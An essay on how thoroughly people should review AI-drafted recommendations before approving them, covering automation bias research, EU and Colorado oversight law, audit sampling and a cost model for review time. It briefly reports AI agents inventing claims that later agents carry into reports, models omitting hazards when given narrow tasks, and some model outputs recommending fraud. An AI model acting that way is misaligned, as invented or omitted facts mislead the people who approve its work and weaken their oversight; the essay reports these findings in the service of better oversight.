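# How deeply people should check AI-drafted recommendations before approving them

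## What a review of an AI-drafted recommendation involves

An AI-drafted recommendation is a proposed decision, with reasons, that an AI system writes for a person to approve, change or reject. It might concern a loan, a job applicant or a contract. The approver usually starts with a summary of the recommendation and its grounds. The underlying data are the documents and figures on which the recommendation is based, and the action log, which is the automatic record of what an AI agent did, as distinct from the agent's own description of it. Before signing, the approver has to decide on the depth of review, which is how far to check the underlying data rather than rely on the summary.

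*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies, including the EU's data protection regulation (Article 22) and its AI Act (Article 14). But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which sets out a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, points out that a record of human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct.

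In an invented example, a purchasing director is asked to approve an AI-drafted recommendation to accept a supplier's three-year, $40 million offer. The summary says the price is below market, but it omits an indexation clause in the contract file, under which the price rises in step with a published index. The clause would cost the company $400,000. Even if every sentence in the summary is true, the director would be approving a different deal from the one it describes.

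### From the data to the approval

The AI system gathers data, analyses them and writes a summary, and then a person approves the recommendation. An error can enter at any step, and later steps can hide it.

When the system gathers data, the typical fault is missing information. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on production work, included a research task that called for coverage of failed AI start-ups. No model reported the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent case. The models searched for AI agent start-ups in general, found mostly news of successful funding rounds, and didn't go on to search for failures or bankruptcies. Someone reading the finished reports would have found no false statement about the sale, because the reports didn't mention it.

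Mistakes in analysis are more familiar. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), which classifies errors by the stage of work at which they occur, lists extracting figures incorrectly, miscalculating, and attaching a fact to the wrong person or company. Arithmetic may be the smaller worry, because in *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents tried to rediscover published scientific findings, most errors arose in planning the research and drawing conclusions from it. An approver can find a wrong sum by adding it up again, but that check won't reveal a bad plan, such as comparing the supplier's price with the wrong market, because the sums can all still be correct.

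Writing the summary adds its own errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and assemble a report with citations. In one system, AI-Q, they found factual or citation errors in 3.8% of the extracts an agent took from a single document, but in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote to combine several documents. In the three systems' final reports, the cited sources supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims.

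An unsupported claim is not always false. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were inventions, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In the system with the lowest score, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% were inventions. The sample was small, at 20 research questions, and the AI judge behind these figures agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences. The most awkward finding for an approver may be a single case that Hirsch and colleagues reconstructed, in which a searching agent made up a claim and later agents carried it faithfully into the final report. Comparing the report with the notes behind it would not have revealed the error.

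A summary can also leave out things the system was able to detect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, given a narrow task, omit hazards they would otherwise report. A system told to compare prices might likewise omit a clause that it would have flagged if asked about risks.

Approval is the last chance to catch an error, and one that remains in the draft after review is called an escaped error. In the supplier case, the clause could have dropped out at any earlier step. The system may never have opened that part of the file, may have read the clause and treated it as unimportant, or may have included the cost in its analysis and then left it out of the summary. The director would see the same summary in all three cases. The action log could at least show whether the system opened the document.

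### Five depths of review

Depth of review runs from a glance at the proposal to a fresh analysis:

1. Reading the recommendation. The approver looks only at the proposed decision. This is enough to stop a proposal that is plainly out of bounds, such as a purchase from a supplier the company has barred.
2. Reading the summary and reasons. The approver also follows the argument, and can catch contradictions and weak inferences among the facts that the summary contains.
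3. Spot-checking cited sources. The approver opens some of the sources and compares them with the claims that cite them. The check catches errors that happen to fall in the sample, and a bad result is a reason to go deeper.
4. Checking every decisive claim against the data. A claim is decisive if the decision would change were the claim false. The approver traces each one back to the documents, the figures or the action log.
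5. Redoing the analysis independently. The approver or a colleague starts from the underlying data and reaches a conclusion without using the draft's plan, its choice of evidence or its calculations.

At the first two levels, the director cannot find the indexation clause. At the third, finding it depends on which source the director happens to open. The market survey supports the words "below market", so a director who checks only the survey will miss the clause, but one who opens the contract may notice it. At the fourth level, the director has to compare the claim about price with the contract's pricing terms, which include the clause.

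Even the fourth level can miss omissions, because the approver takes the list of claims from the draft. If the missing clause had dealt with termination instead of price, checking the summary's claims might not have led the approver to it. An independent analysis avoids that problem but takes much longer, and it will still repeat any error in the data.

The levels describe what a person opens and does, but people can open a document without taking it in. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on the raw readings to see them, so the researchers could record what share of the necessary readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. They had warned everyone to cross-check every time. When the aid gave a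 wrong diagnosis, 11 participants accepted it. Six of them had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened every reading they needed to spot the error, but four of them seemed not to have properly registered what they saw. Eleven people are too few to support a rate, and the great majority of participants rejected the diagnosis. Still, a record that the approver opened every file is weaker evidence of a careful check than it appears.

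### What makes up the stakes

The stakes are the loss from approving a wrong recommendation. One component is the size of that loss, which is easy to confuse with the size of the deal. The supplier's contract is worth $40 million, but the error in it would cost $400,000.

Who bears the loss also matters. A company that overpays a supplier harms itself and has the motive and means to investigate, while a person wrongly refused a benefit by an agency may have neither. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore recommends that people approve cases individually when they exceed a certain value or the decision affects a vulnerable population, and that the rest receive lighter supervision.

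How easily a decision can be reversed is a separate question. The director could correct a mistaken one-off order within days, perhaps with just an apology, but a signed three-year contract binds the company unless the supplier agrees to change it.

Another factor is the chance that somebody would notice the error later. The company would probably discover the indexation clause once the price on its invoices began to rise, though too late to bargain over it. An employer that mistakenly rejects a good job applicant gets no such sign, because it never sees how the applicant would have done. Errors that go unnoticed can also repeat, because nobody learns to distrust the system and it keeps drafting recommendations in the same way.

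None of these components measures how likely the draft is to be wrong. A system may be very reliable on large contracts and often wrong on small ones, or the reverse.

### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In a study first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and described the bias as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant searching for information. The bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, like a director whose summary lacks the indexation clause. It also leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite other evidence.

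In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and its users followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, against 84 for those without it.

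In a further experiment, Skitka gave some participants a second crew member and added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for others, but neither measure reduced errors. Training people about the bias lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. Participants showed no general preference for the machine when they read written scenarios that set its advice beside the gauge readings and stated how reliable each was. Skitka concluded that people mostly fail to look at the other evidence, rather than looking at it and discounting it. But some participants in the spacecraft experiment did look and still went wrong. That experiment also suggests that experience helps. Of the 44 participants who had already seen the aid fail once, two accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

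Expertise seems to offer limited protection against over-reliance on automation, so findings from students in a laboratory may also apply to purchasing directors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that people grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* reports that the review found the effects in both novices and experts, and that training alone does not prevent them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength varies with the task, the interface and the user's accountability.

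Rubber-stamping is approval without an inspection that could have changed the decision. Automation bias is one cause, but an approver without that bias may do the same with 200 items in the queue. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, from the study of industrial control rooms, that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. It links this to Ben Green's 2022 argument that human-oversight policies for government algorithms work in practice as rubber stamps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats case-by-case approval as the strongest but slowest form of control, and one that decays into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the work of overseeing also erodes, over time, the abilities that oversight needs. A company can therefore set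 up a checkpoint, where work stops until a person has reviewed it, and collect a full set of signatures with hardly any inspection behind them.

### Three answers to the question of depth

One answer is to base the depth of review on the stakes, so that people closely inspect a recommendation whenever a mistake in it would be harmful, hard to undo or hard to notice. Another is to base it on the expected benefit of checking, which depends on how often the drafts are wrong, how often a reviewer would find the error, how much harm the error would do and how much time the review takes. A third, more radical answer is to stop relying on people to inspect each output and focus instead on controls that still work when the approver is not paying attention.

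## The case for setting review depth by the stakes

An organisation that ties review to the stakes works out in advance how much harm a wrong approval could do and sets a depth of review for each level of harm. The purchasing director's company might let managers approve orders under $50,000 after reading the summary and reasons, require them to check every decisive claim for orders above $1 million, and require an independent analysis of any contract above $20 million. The supplier's $40 million offer would then go to somebody who starts from the contract file and has a good chance of finding the indexation clause.

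### Why fix the depth in advance

The best argument for fixed tiers is that approvers who choose the depth case by case can miss the signs that a draft needs a closer check. They usually choose after reading the summary, and a summary that omits a hazard gives them no reason to look further. Skitka's simulated flights suggest that people with an automated aid mostly fail to look at other evidence, so letting them decide when to look won't help much. Approvers also have an incentive to skip the check, because it takes an hour of their time today, while a missed error may cost somebody else money next year. With a fixed tier, the company chooses the depth before the draft exists, so a persuasive draft can't influence the choice.

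Stakes are also easier to establish than error rates. The director can read the value, length and exit terms in the contract. She would need a record of past drafts that somebody had checked in depth to know how often the system errs on such contracts, and a company that has just bought the system has none.

Fixed tiers make review predictable, so a company can hire enough reviewers and tell suppliers how long a decision will take. They also make it easier to hold people accountable, because after a loss the board can check whether the required review took place, which is simpler than judging whether the approver's instinct was reasonable. Courts ask a similar question about boards, as in the Delaware case *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Fixed tiers also mean that two tenants facing the same kind of eviction get the same level of review, however much each official trusts the software.

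### Legal duties in decisions about people

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. Its high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

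Article 14 does not specify how thoroughly the overseer must check the underlying data. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify such a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The instruction about automation bias may also achieve less than intended, since training did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

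The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, covers the reviewer's role in more detail. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can avoid the article by having a person decide, but only if that person's involvement is meaningful. Under guidelines that EU regulators adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Taken literally, that last condition rules out approval based on a summary alone.

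In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had closed four drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber argued that two members of its risk team made the final decision, under internal protocols that required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. According to *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, the court found human intervention plausible for only one driver, whom Uber had interviewed first. For the other three, Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's view that such reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The lower court had sided with Uber on this point. Any company with fixed tiers could face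 the same problem of having a written rule that requires a thorough review but being unable to show that anybody carried one out.

A much larger penalty in 2026 is less informative about how deep a review should be. In August, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the Dutch authority had no review to assess. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and maintains that people now take part in these decisions.

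Even a conscientious person at the end of the process may not be enough. In a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers AI outputs that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, housing and credit. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the detailed rules that the attorney general adopted in November 2026. If an AI system ranks, scores or recommends a candidate, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the state presumes that the output influenced the decision. The employer then has the burden of proving that it didn't.

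In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores. The manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the sample reviews and interviews, but a manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed or analyzed substantial information other than the AI output, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) had proposed two possible standards in August. Under one, the test was whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output, and a judgment the person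 recorded before the output became available counted as rebuttal evidence. The other focused on independent analysis, authority and understanding of the subject. The adopted list is closer to the second but adds a time requirement, which an approver with 200 items in the queue would find hard to meet.

Business groups wanted more emphasis on the reviewer's authority. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* proposed that the signs of meaningful involvement could include authority to review relevant information and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. But a reviewer can have all of that authority and still rubber-stamp every draft. The adopted rules call for evidence that the reviewer used that authority.

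If an employer rebuts the presumption, the Act does not apply to the decision. Failing to rebut it does not break the law, but the employer must then give a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days and, on request and where commercially reasonable, a human review within 45 days. Colorado's law therefore gives employers a reason to review in depth before deciding, but does not require it. California's rules, which start on the same day, work similarly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where a business decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

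The stakes more directly affect the review that a rejected person can request in Colorado. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome. It required the reviewer's knowledge of the subject to match the consequences of the decision. Whether a review was commercially reasonable depended on factors including the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at the primary evidence and the cost. If the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumed that the company could afford the review.

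Two examples in the draft show how far the required depth could vary. In the first, a landlord refuses to renew a lease because its software counted rental violations that the tenant had been cleared of. Checking that the software worked properly would not reveal the error, because the software never had the missing facts, so the reviewer must consider the tenant's evidence. In the second, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and need not examine the underlying evidence. The stakes explain only part of this difference, because the tenant had also pointed to a specific omission and the customer had not.

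Enforcement has not begun. Staney reports that the rules are not final and that a court order, issued in a challenge by the AI company xAI, suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

Colorado's Act, as the General Assembly passed it, does not cover a tool that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review. This exclusion would not protect a tool that also recommends whom to hire. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exemption for systems that perform only a preparatory task, unless they profile people. A recruiter who glances at an AI score therefore triggers Colorado's presumption, but one who relies entirely on an AI summary of the applicant's file may not, even if the summary leaves out the applicant's best reference.

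### What lawyers and auditors have to verify

None of these rules apply to the director's purchase, because they cover decisions about individuals and hers is about a supplier's contract. Her duties come mainly from company policy, and the professions offer better models for that policy than these rules do.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, sets out how US lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. It is advisory but interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form. Lawyers may not hand over their professional judgment to the tool, and before filing anything in court they must review its output, including the legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors. For other work, how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer may need to do little checking when brainstorming with a tool that was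 built for legal work and has served them well before.

The opinion's example of contract review is close to the director's problem. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found them accurate. The opinion gives no size for this test, but a small test can make an unreliable tool look accurate. A tool that got 9.5% of contracts wrong would still have a one in 20 chance of making no errors in a test of 30. Among 300 contracts, that error rate could mean more than two dozen faulty summaries, any of which might omit an indexation clause.

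Auditors have the most developed rules for matching evidence to risk. International Standard on Auditing 330 requires more persuasive evidence when the auditor assesses a higher risk that an account contains a material misstatement, meaning one that could reasonably be expected to influence people who rely on the accounts. Under the standards, a document that the auditor obtains directly from an outside party is generally more reliable than one the company supplies, and asking the company's staff is not normally enough by itself. Like an answer from staff, an AI-written summary may be correct, but it comes from the party whose work is under review.

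Suppose a company has a pre-tax profit of $20 million and a purchase ledger of $60 million. Auditors often set materiality at around 5% of profit, here $1 million. They then work to a lower figure, called performance materiality, to allow for errors they miss. At 75% of materiality, this is $750,000. The auditor picks individual dollars from the ledger at random and examines the invoice behind each. If false invoices make up $750,000 of the ledger, each pick has a 1.25% chance of landing on one. The chance that *n* picks all miss is 0.9875^*n*.

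An auditor who considers the ledger risky and accepts only a 5% chance of missing the problem needs 239 picks. If other evidence already makes an error unlikely, the auditor might accept a 20% chance, which takes 128 picks. The amount of money is the same in both cases, but the riskier ledger needs nearly twice as many picks. Auditors therefore start from how large an error would be but also consider how likely it is. The bar association's opinion similarly starts from the stakes and also gives credit for a tool's record.

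Materiality also depends on who is making the decision. The indexation clause would cost $400,000, well below the $1 million that matters to the company's investors. The director, who is deciding whether to accept this supplier's price, needs a much lower threshold.

### Reviews without a stated depth

A tier that requires only "human review" can fail where it should help most, because a signature satisfies it. A company can set the depth by naming the documents the approver must open. It can also check what the reviewer was able to see and change, which is the kind of test the Amsterdam court and Colorado apply. For the supplier's contract, the company would check that the approver had the pricing terms and enough time to read them, could refuse the deal, and gave reasons specific to it.

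Colorado's August draft applied this idea to record-keeping. Companies would have had to record the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the primary evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification of the result. This is much more than a signature, but a reviewer may not open the available evidence, and some participants in the spacecraft experiment opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Specific written reasons are better evidence of a careful review, though an approver could ask an AI system to write those too.

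Disagreement with the system is a limited test of how carefully people review its drafts. Hennis suggests that reviewers should depart from the system's proposals often enough to prove that they can, and Colorado accepts a contrary decision as evidence of independence. But if the system is accurate, a careful reviewer may find very little to overturn. If a company counted reversals as proof of diligence, reviewers could satisfy it by rejecting a few sound drafts. A fairer test would be to plant known errors among the drafts and see whether reviewers find them.

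### Splitting and small errors

Value thresholds give people a reason to stay below them. To avoid the independent analysis, a manager could split the $40 million purchase into three annual contracts of about $13 million, each under the $20 million line. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that Czech public contracts bunched just below the values at which stricter tendering rules began.

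The usual reply is to count related transactions together. EU procurement law forbids public buyers from splitting a purchase in a way that takes it outside the rules, unless they have objective reasons. US banks must add up the cash transactions they know a customer has made in a day to decide whether the total requires a report. The director's company could likewise add up everything it expects to buy from one supplier over three years and apply the tier for that total to each purchase.

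That would not catch small errors spread over many suppliers. Suppose the company places 2,000 orders a year at $20,000 each, and its AI system uses an outdated price list that makes every order 1% too expensive. Each error is $200, too small to justify anyone's time, but together they cost $400,000 a year, as much as the indexation clause. Each supplier's total could still be well below any threshold. The orders share a price list, so the company would have to group decisions by the model, template or data source behind them as well as by the other party.

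Auditing standards also address accumulation by requiring auditors to list the misstatements they find, apart from clearly trivial ones, and judge whether the uncorrected ones are material together. Three $400,000 errors would exceed the $1 million limit in the example above, although each is well below it. But auditors can only add up errors that somebody has found, and nobody opens the data for recommendations on the lowest tier.

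Closely reviewing a small random sample of orders fills much of that gap. If the outdated price list affects every order, one proper check can expose it. If it affects one order in ten, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one bad order, since 0.9^30 is about 0.04. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault. A sample of that size would probably miss a rare error that does great damage in a single order, so the company has to rely on its thresholds for those errors.

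The amount of money involved can also be a poor measure of the stakes. A $5,000 payment may be a bribe, and a cheap software licence may expose every customer's records. In 1999, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying only on a percentage to judge materiality. A small misstatement can matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides an unlawful transaction or conceals a breach of a loan agreement. A company can add similar triggers to its review tiers, such as any payment to a public official or any clause that lets the price change after signing. The price-change trigger would have sent the supplier's contract for close review at any value, but only if the approver checked the contract for the clause instead of relying on the draft to mention it.

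### The cost of the top tier

Each added trigger sends more work to the top review tier. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint is fair, and it also applies to review tiers that companies set for themselves. If a company demands more close reviews than its staff have time for, they will either delay decisions or, less noticeably, sign without looking.

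A tier based on stakes also doesn't account for how good the drafts are. If the company signs 50 contracts a year above $20 million and an independent analysis takes 40 hours, the top tier requires 2,000 hours a year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. That total is the same whether one draft in five contains a serious error or one in 5,000. Below a break-even error rate, the checking costs more than it saves. Defenders of fixed tiers can answer that nobody knows the error rate for rare, large contracts, and that a company that relaxes its checks will have fewer chances to find out. That answer is strong for a new system but weakens as the company accumulates drafts it has checked in depth. Trials of risk-based review can test whether such records can identify the cases that need close attention.

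## The case for setting review depth by what checking is expected to gain

At $200 an hour, a 40-hour independent analysis of a contract costs the director's company $8,000. If one draft in five contains a $400,000 error, signing the drafts unread would cost an average of $80,000 per contract, and the analysis is well worth its price. If only one in 5,000 does, the average loss is $80, and the analysis costs far more than it could save. Besides the stakes, the company therefore needs to know how often its drafts are wrong, how long a reviewer takes to find an error, and how much it costs to repair one before signing.

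The mathematics of this choice comes from submarine hunting. During the Second World War, the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues worked for the US Navy on how to search efficiently, and Koopman (1957) later published the part on how best to distribute searching effort. The theory starts by assuming that a searcher looks steadily without learning more about where the target is, so the chance of still not having found it shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) considered this pattern fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses, and solved the problem without assuming it.

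Iida (1984) analysed a search in which each unit of time costs money and finding the target earns a reward. If the reward is large enough, the searcher should continue until they find the target. An approver can't follow that rule because the draft may contain no errors, so at some point they have to stop looking and sign.

### What it costs to check

People seem to weigh effort against reward when they decide whether to check a machine. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 online workers, who were asked which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall,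 so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. On mazes of 50 by 50, which take much longer to solve unaided, it reduced wrong acceptances by an estimated 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, which is not in percentage points. On the hardest mazes, people who got the route as a written list of directions accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawing, by 1.63 on the same scale. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw that version accepted no wrong suggestions.

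People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, they accepted 0.93 fewer (0.41 to 1.46) when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In the fifth, participants could give up part of their bonus to see the AI's route, and they gave up more for a drawn route than for a written one. Skitka's finding that people mostly fail to look at other evidence is compatible with this, since looking takes effort. But these were crowd workers earning bonuses of cents, and the drawings made every mistake visible, whereas an AI-written summary of a contract will not.

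Fok and Weld (2023) generalise the point in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an AI's explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets a person verify the answer easily. They reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others they did not, and in the remaining three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same benefit. They classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

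In Fok and Weld's variations on the maze, a route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. If the question is which exit is closest, a route to one exit barely helps, and they expect that people would need to see the shortest route to every exit. Similarly, the director can confirm the price in the supplier's contract within a minute, but she needs competing offers on the same terms to confirm that it is below market, and she has to read the file to confirm that the summary omits nothing important. Some recommendations, such as a forecast that a borrower will repay, cannot be verified in advance.

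Reviewing professional work can take a substantial part of the time needed to do it. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to complete a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). At typical wages, the work would cost $361 and the review $86. The graders were comparing finished pieces of work, so the 109 minutes is only a rough guide to how long it takes to find a particular error.

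### The break-even error rate

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, puts these quantities into one model, with every cost measured in minutes. A draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer checks it for *V* minutes. If there is an error, the average time needed to find it is κ (kappa), and Koopman's pattern gives the chance of finding it:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

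If κ is 60 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in one hour, 86% in two and 95% in three. Each error found takes *R* minutes to repair. The loss from an escaped error is equivalent to *c* minutes of work, which is the money lost divided by the price of a minute of work.

Another minute of checking costs one minute. Its benefit is the chance of finding the error in that minute, multiplied by the saving from finding it, *c* − *R*. At the start, that chance is *q*/κ. The first minute therefore pays for itself only if *q*(*c* − *R*)/κ is greater than 1, which means that *q* must be above

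*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

This is the break-even error rate. When drafts are wrong more often than that, the reviewer should start, but each further minute is worth less than the one before, because by then the search would probably have turned up any error. After *V* minutes the benefit of the next minute has shrunk by the factor e^(−*V*/κ). It equals its cost of one minute when

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

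and that is the best time to stop.

In the supplier case, suppose that 5% of drafts contain an error, that finding one takes 60 minutes on average and that repairing it takes 120. If an escaped error costs $4,000, that is equivalent to 1,200 minutes of work at $200 an hour. Deep checking then breaks even at an error rate of 60/(1,200 − 120), or about 5.6%. The assumed 5% is slightly lower, so deep checking would take more time than it saves. The first minute would save 0.9 minutes on average, and later minutes would save less.

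If the escaped error costs $400,000, like the indexation clause, *c* is 120,000 minutes and the break-even rate falls to about 0.05%. The first minute of checking saves about 100 minutes, and the director should continue for 60 × ln(100) minutes, or about 4.6 hours. Signing a contract unread would cost the company $20,000 on average. With 4.6 hours of checking, the expected total is about $1,140, including repairs and the errors she still misses. The 40-hour analysis would also be better than signing unread, but its $8,000 cost is about seven times the expected total for the shorter check.

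A director who skips the check on the $4,000 risk will sometimes be unlucky, and her board may then ask why nobody looked. Fok and Weld would judge her by the expected results of her policy rather than by how one case turned out, since even a sensible policy produces some losses. That standard is reasonable, but she can use it in her defence only if she wrote down the figures beforehand.

### Better drafts and misplaced trust

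Lijo's model produces its most surprising result when the AI improves. In the table, the $400,000 error stays the same and only the quality of the drafts changes.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 hours | 99.7% | 5 |
| 5% | 4.6 hours | 99% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 hours | 90% | 5 |
| 0.05% | none | none | 5 |
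| 0.01% | none | none | 1 |

A reviewer who follows the rule stops when the remaining chance of an error has fallen to the break-even rate. Better drafts start closer to that rate, so the reviewer stops sooner, and just as many errors escape. Each tenfold improvement in the drafts saves 138 minutes of checking. Fewer errors escape only when the drafts are so good that checking is not worth the time at all. Lijo notes that this is Koopman's result for a search of a single place. Until drafts are that good, a company has to make checking faster to reduce escaped errors, for instance by linking each claim to the exact clause behind it. Halving κ to 30 minutes would halve the break-even rate and the number of escaped errors.

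Reviewing everything also limits how much time AI can save. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the experts. But when they added the time to review each attempt once, and to redo the 61% that were not better than an expert's version, the speedup fell to 1.12 times. Lijo calculates that even if every attempt were acceptable, 109 minutes of review would cap the speedup at about 3.6 times. Newer models fail less often than GPT-5, but that does not raise the cap. Patwardhan and colleagues also warn that their estimates do not account for catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts as catastrophic, including some that gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

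All of this assumes that the reviewer knows how often the drafts contain errors. Suppose the director believes that 0.5% of them do when the true figure is 5%. She stops after 2.3 hours instead of 4.6, which saves about $460 of her time. But ten times as many errors get past her, which adds about $1,800 in expected losses, so the company is about $1,340 worse off per contract. If she instead believes the rate is 50%, she checks for 2.3 hours too long. The extra time costs $460 but prevents $180 in expected losses, so the net loss is only about $280.

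In general, if someone underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* and still does some checking, the loss is κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes. Over-trust by a factor of ten loses 6.7κ minutes, while equal under-trust loses only 1.4κ, because escaped errors rise in proportion to *m* but checking time changes only with its logarithm. The loss from over-trust is also hard to see, since a manager who looks at timesheets would conclude that the over-trusting director is more productive. Lijo has tested this prediction only on AI reviewers, but it is a good reason for a company to start with too much checking and cut back later.

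### How many clean drafts justify skipping review

A company can stop checking when its drafts are wrong less often than the break-even rate, but it first has to find out whether they are. Suppose it audits *k* drafts thoroughly and finds no errors. If the true error rate were exactly *q*†, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *q*†)^*k*. This chance falls below 5% when *k* reaches about 3/*q*†.

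If an error that escapes review costs $4,000, the company needs 53 clean drafts, which it could collect in a few weeks if its AI system drafts many small purchases. For a $400,000 error, it needs about 6,000. A company that signs 50 large contracts a year would take 120 years to collect that many, and its AI supplier would replace the model many times before then, weakening the old evidence each time. Testing the system on archived contracts would be quicker, but 6,000 audits of 4.6 hours each would take 27,600 hours.

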